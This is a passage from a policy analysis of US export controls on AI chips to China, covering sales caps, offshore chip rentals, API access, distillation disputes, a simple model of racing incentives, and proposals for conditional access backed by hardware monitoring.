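Patel doubted that the preference would last. He pointed out that Chinese companies came to lead in electric cars and smartphones even though Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years, and that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang answered that programmers can't switch chips overnight the way drivers can switch car brands, which is why the x86 and ARM processor designs have been so hard to displace. He accepted that a lab can move its models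 to other chips with a lot of work.

Both are probably right, but about different customers. A large lab can afford the engineers to make a second kind of chip work, while a small company or a university will use whatever runs without trouble. That weakens lock-in among the few Chinese labs able to train leading models, where Washington would most want it. Huawei is also reportedly writing software that would let CUDA programs run on its own chips. It did something similar with its phone operating system, which ran Android apps until Huawei launched a version without Android in 2024.

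American chips would depend more on software to attract buyers under Moolenaar's threshold than under Lutnick's "fourth best" approach. If an American chip can be at most 10 percent better than Huawei's, customers have little reason to choose it for its speed. They would buy it because they know CUDA, or because Huawei has sold out.

A tight cap also conflicts with the aim of taking Huawei's customers. The SCALE Act lists "crowding out" Chinese chipmakers with American hardware as US policy, but American firms would have to satisfy most Chinese demand to do that. Under a 5 or 10 percent cap, most Chinese companies that wanted Nvidia's chips could not get them and would go to Huawei anyway. Huang's approach of selling much more avoids this problem, but it also adds much more to China's compute. Even then, Huawei would lose few sales until its memory shortage eases.

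### Beijing's aims after 2022

Rhodium mainly objects that the policy came too late. It thinks keeping China on American technology was arguably workable before October 2022, when Chinese companies had little reason to fear losing their supply. The controls then convinced Beijing that it could not let its economy depend on its chief rival, and selling a few more chips would not change its mind. Chinese companies would use them to gain computing power while continuing to invest in Huawei as insurance.

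Chinese statements fit this reading. Khawam quotes Wei Shaojun, of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, telling state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Lutnick's remark about addiction probably made matters worse. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that it spurred China's effort to move away from foreign chips.

Sacks himself had doubts within days of Trump's H200 announcement, saying that China had worked out the American strategy and was choosing domestic chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Beijing later restricted H200 imports, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

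Huang's claim that Chinese developers still want American chips is fair, given the applications to sell them 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. But the dependence argument relies on developers' preferences, which the Chinese government can overrule. Rhodium noted in 2025 that the government already had ways to do so, including 2024 energy-efficiency rules that technically barred companies from installing the H20.

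A sliding scale may encourage the chip industry it is supposed to hold back. Rhodium points out that if Washington sells better chips whenever Chinese ones improve, Beijing has an extra reason to improve them. A quantity cap partly offsets this incentive. While the cap binds, an extra Chinese chip only replaces an import, so a planner who cared only about total compute would gain little by making more. But a planner who feared another cut-off would still want the Chinese chip, and could cite the SCALE Act as grounds for that fear. The act would hold China to a twentieth of America's compute and make it US policy to limit China's ability to produce its own AI hardware.

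## The case for offering remote computing or models instead of chips

A cap on chip sales can slow the growth of China's stock of chips, but the United States cannot take back a chip it has sold. Renting avoids this problem because the supplier keeps the chips. A supplier could restrict access further by offering only finished models. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad on a large scale, so there is more evidence about renting than about most other forms of graded access.

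### Renting instead of selling

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. That week, RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that the deal gave up leverage and that renting the chips would be better.

When an American cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft buys Nvidia chips and rents access to them to Chinese customers, both Nvidia and the cloud company earn money. RAND also expects renting to give the United States more control. The cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, and each renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas a company that buys chips replaces them only every three or four years. The cloud company can also check whether its customers have ties to the Chinese military, and a customer would find it harder to pass on its access than to resell a chip.

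The case for remote access dates back to at least 2023, when Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* criticised the October 2022 controls for blocking harmless commercial buyers in China while leaving determined buyers able to smuggle chips or legally rent them. In September 2025, Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compared a chip to a generator, whose maker has no say over what the owner powers with it. An electricity company, by contrast, controls supply and price for as long as the customer needs power.

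The electricity comparison makes renting look safer than it is. Cutting off a Chinese lab would delay its next model, but the lab would keep every model it had already trained and downloaded.

The argument about renewals also depends on how long the contracts last. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new computing power for five to seven years. Contracts that long come up for renewal less often than customers would buy new chips. The US government could still intervene mid-contract, but the data-centre operator would then have to break its commitment to the customer.

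### Offering only models

Very few people have proposed giving rivals access to models but not to chips. A Just Security article closes by suggesting "exporting American AI models and applications" instead of renting out chips, but does not say which models or on what terms. Opinion in Congress has been moving the other way. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the US government to treat remote access to advanced chips or models as equivalent to an export.

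Besides a plain API, a developer can offer hosted fine-tuning. The customer sends training examples, such as a hospital's past case notes, and the developer uses them to adapt a copy of the model on its own servers. The table compares both options with rented chips.

| | Rented chips | Hosted fine-tuning | Plain API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user train a frontier model? | Yes, with enough chips | No, only adapt the developer's model | No, but it can use the answers to improve a model of its own |
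| Can the provider see the use? | Partly; it knows who pays and how much they use, but usually doesn't inspect the work | Yes, including the training examples | Yes, every query and answer |
| Can access be ended? | Yes, but the user keeps any weights it has downloaded | Yes, and the user loses the adapted model | Yes, but the user keeps past answers |
| How far does it replace owning chips? | Almost completely for training and most business use | For running specialised applications | For running general applications |

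Tan notes that autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions still require chips on site, but that rented chips in a distant data centre are good enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. A policy of renting would therefore prevent some military uses and very little else.

An API could meet most of the needs of a Chinese hospital or retailer, which has no wish to train a large model. It would also save China some chips, because American data centres would handle queries that Chinese ones would otherwise have to answer. But an API does almost nothing for a company like DeepSeek, whose business is making models. The service becomes less useful to the American supplier's competitors as the supplier keeps more control over it.

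### How Chinese companies rented abroad

Tan describes two gaps in the law that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips freely until November 2026. BIS could have made chip exports to data centres abroad conditional on the buyer not renting to Chinese companies, but it had not done so, and the diffusion rule's limited restrictions on renting never took effect. BIS had little power over data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company operating there is not an export.

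The August 2026 article *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, explains that a Chinese customer could still break US law if it was on an American blacklist and had no permission, if it lied to the provider about its own ownership, or if it smuggled the chips into China.

heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* covers a report that Google and Microsoft were renting out Nvidia chips to Chinese customers at data centres outside China. Many of the largest known deals, however, were with other providers. Tan reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in Indonesia. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, ByteDance, TikTok's creator, was reportedly getting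 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H100. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, the three deals compare as follows:

| Customer | Chips | In H100s, about | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 5,200 | 18 months |
| Tencent | 15,000 | 34,000 | 12 weeks |
| ByteDance | 36,000 | 82,000 | 5 weeks |

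ByteDance's share alone would roughly match the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia described earlier, and ByteDance's engineers would have Nvidia's better software. US licences reportedly limit each Chinese customer to buying 75,000 H200s (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). The 36,000 rented B200s would give ByteDance about 9 percent more processing power than 75,000 H200s.

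Tan uses INF Tech to illustrate the argument that individual rentals may be too small to matter, since 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but are "orders of magnitude fewer" than a company needs to train one. That is fair for the largest American models, but the same chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about three weeks.

King also tries to estimate how much computing power China rents in total. About 20 million H100-equivalents were on the world market between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the computing power that leading American labs use leaves about 9 million available to rent. This is an upper limit on China's use, and far too high as an estimate, since the rest of the world rents chips too. Adding up the deals that journalists have reported gives 670,000, which King thinks is probably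 closer to the truth.

That is almost the same as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. King calculates that 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by over 60 percent, but the increase is smaller if China has more chips of its own than King assumes. It is about a third if China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's figures imply, and about a quarter if China had 2.8 million, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates. Even a quarter is a large addition from a source that the chip controls had left open.

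### What they trained there

Chinese companies used the rented chips for some of their most important models. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia. Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* adds that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States moved to restrict the H20. Chinese companies therefore made more use of offshore computing, which was still legal, after Washington cut off legal sales of the chip.

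People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training models abroad and running them at home. This makes good use of scarce chips, because training is harder on Huawei's. It also limits what the United States could achieve by cutting the companies off from computing abroad, since the services Chinese users depend on daily run on chips inside China.

The evidence about Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, is more contested. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training it on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around the export controls. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that the US government also accused the company of buying Blackwell systems, which would be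 legally different from renting them.

There is now some technical evidence about which chips Chinese developers use. When a developer starts training a model, it fills the weights with random numbers, and different generations of chip produce slightly different patterns. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looked for traces of these numbers in published weights. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, including Kimi K3, matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. For two of the six, the researchers confirmed the match by generating the random numbers on real Blackwell chips.

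This is strong evidence that the four companies had access to Blackwells, but weaker evidence that they did all their training on them, because the traces come from the first step. The method also can't distinguish a rented chip in Thailand from a smuggled one in Inner Mongolia, so it can't show how much of China's recent progress came from renting.

### How much control the rentals gave

RAND had proposed renting out computing power through American cloud companies, but many of the actual rentals offered less control. Part of the money also went outside the United States. In Tencent's deal, Nvidia was paid for the chips, but the rent goes to a Japanese company.

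The customer checks were often weak. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes how Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia that belonged to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for possible smuggling. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, owned by a Cayman Islands company that ultimately belonged to Alibaba. Buyers of Nvidia's chips rarely name their Chinese clients, though renting to them was legal.

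Some operators also had little reason to ask questions. Before the ByteDance deal, Aolani reportedly had about $100 million of hardware. The deal was for more than $2.5 billion, so Aolani would have depended on ByteDance for nearly all its business.

Tan points out that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers do with rented chips, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical ability to do so. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American providers about their foreign customers abroad. The government could therefore learn a good deal about Chinese AI projects that rent chips from these providers. Tan suspects this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries.

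The location of the chips therefore matters a great deal to RAND's case. Tan warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, and treats this as a reason to restrict both. Someone who agrees with RAND would see that shift as an improvement, because American companies would collect the rent and American officials could more easily see who was renting and cut them off. But Chinese companies that now avoid American data centres might go without or rely on Huawei instead.

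The best evidence that rented chips give the United States leverage came after it began to restrict them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would be a serious setback, and the estimate is probably truthful, though it comes from anonymous sources and a company facing new restrictions has some reason to exaggerate the harm.

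The possibility of a cut-off gave Chinese companies a reason to rent more chips at once, the opposite of what a government hoping to slow them down would want. On 9 November, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its partners. Three days later, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese companies contacting data centres to reserve chips before Washington acted.

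An operator can end a customer's access in seconds, but the US government has to consider how China might retaliate. Tan recalls that when the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. Tan also describes cloud controls as a lever that the administration "can pull only once", because Chinese companies would then rely less on American computing power. The November rule already used some of that leverage by limiting large rentals.

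Renting also interferes with the policy of selling limited numbers of chips. According to Tan, easy access to the best chips abroad is one reason Beijing feels less dependent on the chips Washington offers to sell it. A Chinese lab that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less to lose if its government turns down H200s. Anyone who wants to use chip sales as a bargaining tool therefore has to decide what to do about rentals too.

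### Company bans and the distillation dispute

Most restrictions on China's use of American models have come from the companies that make the models. OpenAI withdrew its API from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies, including those based outside China. Many Chinese users have kept their access through intermediaries, which the companies have not been able to fully prevent.

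The companies worry most about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to train their own models on answers from its model, Claude. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI reported that most of the distillation it had detected seemed to come from China. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but said the problem was not limited to China.

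In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that China's progress came from self-reliance and openness, and objected to politicizing technology. In the remarks Caijing quotes, he did not say whether Moonshot had distilled the model.

These figures come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't easily check them. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), the total would be 16 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 900 times as many. Good answers from a stronger model can be far more useful than ordinary text, particularly for teaching a model to reason. Distillation therefore lets a lab get more from its chips, but the lab still needs a great deal of computing power to build the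 model that learns from those answers.

The American companies responded by checking accounts more strictly and getting better at detecting suspicious use. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the government to treat distillation through false accounts as industrial espionage and to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Commerce Department's blacklist.

The companies' own measures seem to be having some effect. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the release was delayed partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on renting could push it into 2027. If that is right, Z.AI had been relying on American models to some extent, and American companies can make distillation harder without cutting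 off every user in China. But this is one source's account of one model, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could easily have been late for other reasons.

### What model access is worth to China

The value of an American model to a Chinese user depends on how much better it is than the Chinese alternative. In 2026 the difference was often small. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Caijing says it beat some of them in certain areas. In November Z.AI released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

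Benchmarks probably understate the American lead. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and a model trained on a rival's answers may do better on similar questions than on unfamiliar work. Nearly equal scores are therefore compatible with Anthropic's estimate that the lead is several months or more.

The gap that users experience also depends on how often new models come out. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind the best American one on release day. Its Chinese users are then ten months behind just before each new release, and seven months behind on average. If the interval grows to a year, as Moonshot fears, those figures rise to 16 and ten. American models would then be worth more to these users, even if the gap on release day stayed the same.

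For most Chinese businesses, a lead of seven or even ten months is useful but not essential, since a retailer's chatbot, for example, does not need the best model. The lead could matter more to scientists and programmers working on hard problems, because a model that barely manages a task is worth much more than one that narrowly fails. It might matter most to AI developers, who can use a strong model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

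China's government would have particular reasons to be wary of an American API. It could not use one for secret work without showing the supplier its questions. It can also run Kimi K3, whose weights are public, on its own computers, where no American company can monitor the model or switch it off. Russia and Iran can do the same, though they are much further from producing such models themselves. An American supplier would be asking all three to depend on the United States in exchange for a model a few months ahead of one they can download.

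Model access is a weak substitute for chips in any bargain with China. Chinese developers would gain most from it if they could also train their own models on its answers, which American companies are trying to stop. Rented chips are worth much more to them, as Moonshot's fears about its release schedule suggest. Rented computing power might persuade a Chinese lab to accept conditions, but the lab could also use it to train the models that the United States is worried about.

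## When partial access would weaken the incentive to race

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad and still pay for chips and models of its own, so access can be valuable to China without slowing it down. Whether access slows China depends on how it changes the choice between building and not building. The calculation below illustrates this with made-up numbers, which are not estimates for China or the United States, and it is not a model from the research literature.

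### A state deciding whether to build

Suppose a state gains V if its own AI programme succeeds and nothing if it fails. The programme costs C and has a chance p of success. Under outright denial, the state builds if

pV > C

With V = 100, p = 0.5 and C = 30, the programme brings in 50 on average and costs 30, so the state gains 20 by building.

Now a foreign supplier offers partial access worth A and sets no conditions. The state gets the access whether it builds or not. But a programme that succeeds now adds less, because it replaces something the state already had. Success is worth V − A instead of V, and the state builds if

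p(V − A) > C

If A is 30, the gain from building falls to 0.5 × 70 − 30 = 5. The state still builds, but a small rise in cost would stop it. Access may also help the programme, for example by giving engineers better chips for their experiments. If it raises p to 0.6, the gain rises to 0.6 × 70 − 30 = 12.

Suppose instead that the supplier cuts off any state that builds. Building now means giving up A, so the state builds only if

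pV − C > A

The state stops building because building is worth 20 to it and the offered access is worth 30. This is the simplest form of conditional access, and it works only if the state believes the offer. If the state expects only half of the promised access to last, it values the offer at 15 and builds.

| Policy | Gain from building | Does the state build? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright denial | 50 − 30 = 20 | Yes |
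| Access worth 30, no conditions | 0.5 × 70 − 30 = 5 | Yes |
| Same, but access raises p to 0.6 | 0.6 × 70 − 30 = 12 | Yes |
| Access worth 30, lost by building | 20 − 30 = −10 | No |
| Same, but the state expects half to last | 20 − 15 = 5 | Yes |

With these numbers, every kind of access makes building less attractive than denial does, but building stops only when the offer is both conditional and trusted.

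### What changes the answer

The calculation for unconditional access assumes that a successful programme would do everything the access did. That is roughly right for rented chips, which do the same work as chips a company owns. But if the access serves hospitals and the programme serves the army, the assumption is wrong. The state then wants both, and its gain from building returns to 20.

In a July report, CNAS (2025) relied on this kind of replacement when it recommended giving partner countries access to useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The idea is more plausible for a country that mainly wants to use AI in its public services than for China, which wants to make leading models. A also counts only what the state could not get elsewhere. China can already run Kimi K3 on its own computers, so an American API is worth only what it offers beyond Kimi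 K3.

Access can also backfire by speeding up the rival. With A at 30, if access raises the state's chance of success above about 0.71, the state has a stronger incentive to build than it had under denial. The effect also depends on whether the race is in models or in chips. Selling H200s might raise China's chance of making a leading model and slightly lower its chance of building an independent chip industry.

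A condition is only useful if the supplier can tell when the state breaks it, but the supplier doesn't need to catch every breach. A state that builds secretly gains 5 if it keeps its access and loses 10 if it gets caught and cut off. If the chance of getting caught is d, its expected gain is

5(1 − d) − 10d = 5 − 15d

This is negative once d, the chance of getting caught, is above one in three. That threshold rises if the state doubts the supplier. For a state that expects 80 percent of the access to last, the threshold is two in three.

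Smuggling weakens a condition on access in the same way poor detection does. If a state could replace more than two-thirds of the lost access through smugglers and middlemen, it would build. A conditional offer to China therefore depends on fairly effective denial, and supporters of either policy should want much of the same enforcement.

The state must also trust that enough of the promised access will last. In the example, it has to expect to keep at least two-thirds, or 20 out of 30. That much trust may be hard to establish, since *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that even users in allied countries have lost access to frontier models "without warning".

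The calculation so far covers whether a state builds, but access can also affect how carefully it builds. Suppose a state that is already building could skip its safety tests, which would raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 but cause accidents with an average harm of 8. Under denial, success is worth 100, so skipping the tests gains the state 10 on average, which exceeds the harm, and it skips them. With unconditional access worth 30, success adds only 70, so skipping gains only 7 and the state tests.

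A state that loses less by coming second has less reason to take risks, an argument that Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) make about AI's benefits in general in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. But a state that builds after forfeiting its access has nothing to fall back on, so success is again worth the full 100 to it, and it skips the tests. Forfeiture is the best of these policies at stopping a programme, but any state that builds anyway has as much reason to cut corners as it would under denial.

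### Military motives and the leader's own pace

The biggest omission is the military, which cannot depend on access that a foreign supplier could monitor, or cut off during a war. If military uses add another 40 to the value of a successful programme, the net gain from building is

0.5 × 140 − 30 = 40

and access worth 30 no longer stops it.

The leader's own pace can have the same effect. V is the difference between having a successful programme and not having one, so it grows if falling behind becomes more dangerous. If the United States offered China access while racing ahead as fast as it could, it would raise V and weaken its own offer. The access might also push American companies to go faster if they thought their Chinese customers were catching up.

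*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, where each can improve its chances by taking less care. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. Partial access is least adequate as a substitute for racing when AI promises a decisive military advantage, which is also when the race is most dangerous.

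Shared dangers, by contrast, weaken the incentive to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Root, 2026), models the race to build AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to the model could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, a state that expected its own programme to cause it 10 in damage would put the cost at 40 instead of 30. Access worth a little over 10, rather than a little over 20, would then be enough to stop it from racing. This only works if the state believes in the danger, which is one reason shared evidence about AI risks could matter as much as the size of the offer.

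A real state also has many decision-makers, whose interests can differ. China's leaders may fund domestic chips as insurance while the country's AI companies would happily depend on Nvidia, and different ministries may assign very different values to V.

### The falling cost of copying

C also changes over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study published in August, argues that once someone has shown that an AI capability is possible, copying it tends to get cheaper as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors decide that the capability is worth acquiring. This widens the gap between the number who want it and the number governments will tolerate, so enforcement gets harder and controls can weaken without any change in policy.

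In the earlier example, the state's programme brings in 50 on average. Suppose export controls double its cost from 30 to 60, so the state stops. If the whole cost halved every eight months, as Egan estimated for compute, it would fall to 50, where the programme breaks even, in about two months and to 30 in eight. Real programmes also pay for staff and buildings, which don't get cheaper at that rate, so the controls would delay the programme for longer than this, but still only temporarily.

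A conditional offer loses its effect over time for the same reason. Once the cost falls below 20, the state's net gain is above 30, so access worth 30 is no longer enough to keep it from building. The supplier would have to keep improving the offer to maintain its effect.

Sytsma focuses on keeping dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors, which is a different problem from a race to be first. Cheaper copying mostly helps a rival that is content to follow, so denial should stay effective for longer against one that wants to lead.

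Sytsma advises using the time to prepare defences. Governments could focus on the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability, since these may stay scarce after the models are widespread. For an AI-designed germ, that might mean laboratory supplies. Sytsma also recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors to watch increases.

### Sharing technology to prevent a race

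*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a fuller version of the bargain as a game played over many rounds. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes.

Money sometimes works less well than shared technology for persuading a laggard not to race. If the leader pays the laggard to wait, the gap between them grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

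The size of the gap also matters. When winning is worth a great deal, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little to fear and so doesn't share. The model doesn't establish whether an American lead of several months in AI models, or about tenfold in computing power, falls inside that range.

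This is a problem for proposals to offer China models instead of chips. API access, like money, gives the laggard something useful without preserving its ability to race. That makes it the safest thing for the United States to offer, but for the same reason China has little reason to expect the access to last. Chips and technical knowledge would give China some protection against a broken promise, but they would do so by making it a stronger competitor, which raises p in the earlier example.

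Dennis and colleagues give a similar warning. Sharing technology could narrow the gap enough to bring a state into a race that it would otherwise have stayed out of. They distinguish three things that a leading state could share:

- the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers
- access to finished AI systems
- money, for example from taxes on AI companies

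Money is the least likely of these to help a rival build AI directly, but rich countries have a poor record of sharing it. In 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent more than the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. A government that doubts promises of aid will also be skeptical of an offer to share future AI profits.

Dennis and colleagues' report is mostly about poorer countries, but they also suggest that the United States might consider restricted, conditional sharing with competitors if it gained an extremely dominant position, to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. Stafford and Trager's model, however, suggests that a dominant leader may have the least reason to keep such a promise. China may be more likely to believe an offer if the United States makes it while China is still close enough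 to retaliate by racing.

### Two plans for conditional access

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out the most detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and check that countries follow them. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the standards by selling large quantities of the best chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), both named in the title, link access to civilian nuclear technology to inspections in a similar way.

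Belfield would require a country to regulate any company training a model with more than about 10^26 operations. The company would assess the risks before training, protect the weights from theft, let auditors check its largest data centres, and test the model before release. A country that stopped complying would lose its supply of new chips but could earn it back.

Belfield thinks this threat would be effective because chips go out of date within years or even months, so nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. That is a good argument about a state that wants to lead, but one willing to run slightly older models could keep using its existing chips for much longer.

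The agreement would develop in four steps. First, governments would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner. Initially, this would require reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Second, governments would make each holder responsible for any chip that went missing, and audit a random sample. Third, they would require security features inside the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the final step.

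Some of the security features would let suppliers control chips they have sold, as they can now do only with chips they rent out. One feature could make a chip slow down or stop unless its certificate is regularly renewed. Another would limit the speed of connections between chips, so that a buyer could run models but not combine thousands of chips to train one.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a broader bargain with three commitments. Members would regulate their most advanced AI for safety, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. The benefits could include cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

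O'Keefe sees that the benefits themselves could destabilise the deal. A state might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. If in the earlier example the access had already raised the state's chance of success to 0.6, leaving and building would be worth

0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30

which is exactly what the access is worth. Any further help would make it worth leaving. The benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient while it stays and of little use once it has left, which favours rented chips and APIs over sold chips and weights. O'Keefe also wants the countries that would receive the benefits to help decide what they are.

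Under either plan, members would only have to build advanced AI more carefully, which is a much smaller demand than stopping. In the earlier example, a state that skipped its safety tests gained 10 and lost 8 to accidents, so testing would leave it only 2 worse off. Access worth just over 4 would be enough to persuade it to test, even if access is useful only in the half of cases where its programme fails. Persuading it to stop building would take access worth more than 20. China and the United States would still compete under a deal on safety tests, but both might be able to accept it.

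### Checking that members comply

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI development or enforce limits on it. Some work today. Cloud companies' billing records show who used how many chips and for how long, and a data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of its activity. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but only in cooperating data centres. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide something.

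The tools that a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations, and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip tools would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the on-chip tools would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. If Huawei's output grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, China might not need many American chips by then.

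A more basic difficulty is that a meter in an Nvidia chip measures only that chip's use. To check whether China was keeping to a limit on training, inspectors would also have to monitor Huawei's chips, including those in data centres like the one in Inner Mongolia. Otherwise a Chinese company could run approved work on American chips and move everything else to Chinese ones.

Ansari argues that the tools should aim to reveal tampering, not to make it impossible. The calculation about secret building supports this, since a moderate chance of detection can deter a state that values its access and considers it reliable. Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

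Rented chips would be the easiest place to start, because an American cloud company already has the billing records and can end the service. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when governments restrict AI without providing a supervised alternative, users tend to move to smugglers, offshore providers and models they run themselves, where nobody can monitor them. Monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more of this activity visible, except among people determined to hide it. Gomes is writing mainly about open models and poorer countries, but Chinese companies' use of shell companies and middlemen to rent chips fits the pattern.

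Inspections could meet resistance in the United States too. Belfield writes that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. If China asked to inspect American data centres in return, AI companies would probably object for the same reason.

### Why China might refuse

Belfield doubts that China would be a member of the agency. The United States and China are hostile to each other, China objects to the chip controls that the plan builds on, and the United States and its allies would worry about Chinese spying. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. For China, the Secure Chips Agreement would then start as outright denial with a possible way out. Belfield argues that this is still less hostile than the controls of 2024, which offered no way out.

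Beijing might not see it that way. The countries that control the supply of chips would also write the rules, and Belfield accepts that critics could call it unfair to allow some a dangerous capability and deny it to others. A certificate that could switch off Chinese data centres would be a serious military weakness, however rarely anyone used it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use shared benefits to pressure the recipients, and that a country that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if it lost them.

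China could also wait. Every improvement in Huawei's production makes American chips less valuable to China and its own programme more likely to succeed. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join Chips for Peace, but says that if China builds an independent chip industry, the plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". China could therefore expect better terms later, while the United States has an incentive to make a deal before its chips become easier to replace.

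Another obstacle is that China already has substantial access without promising anything about how it develops AI. Its companies can download leading open models, rent small clusters abroad without a licence, and apply to buy H200s. A conditional offer would have to improve on that, probably with newer chips or much larger rentals, which are also the kinds of access that would most help China train better models.

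It is therefore important to ask China for something it could easily give up. Few leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. Washington could offer larger rentals to labs that publish their evaluations and let outsiders repeat the tests. Such a deal would not require access to every data centre in China, and either side could end it having lost little.

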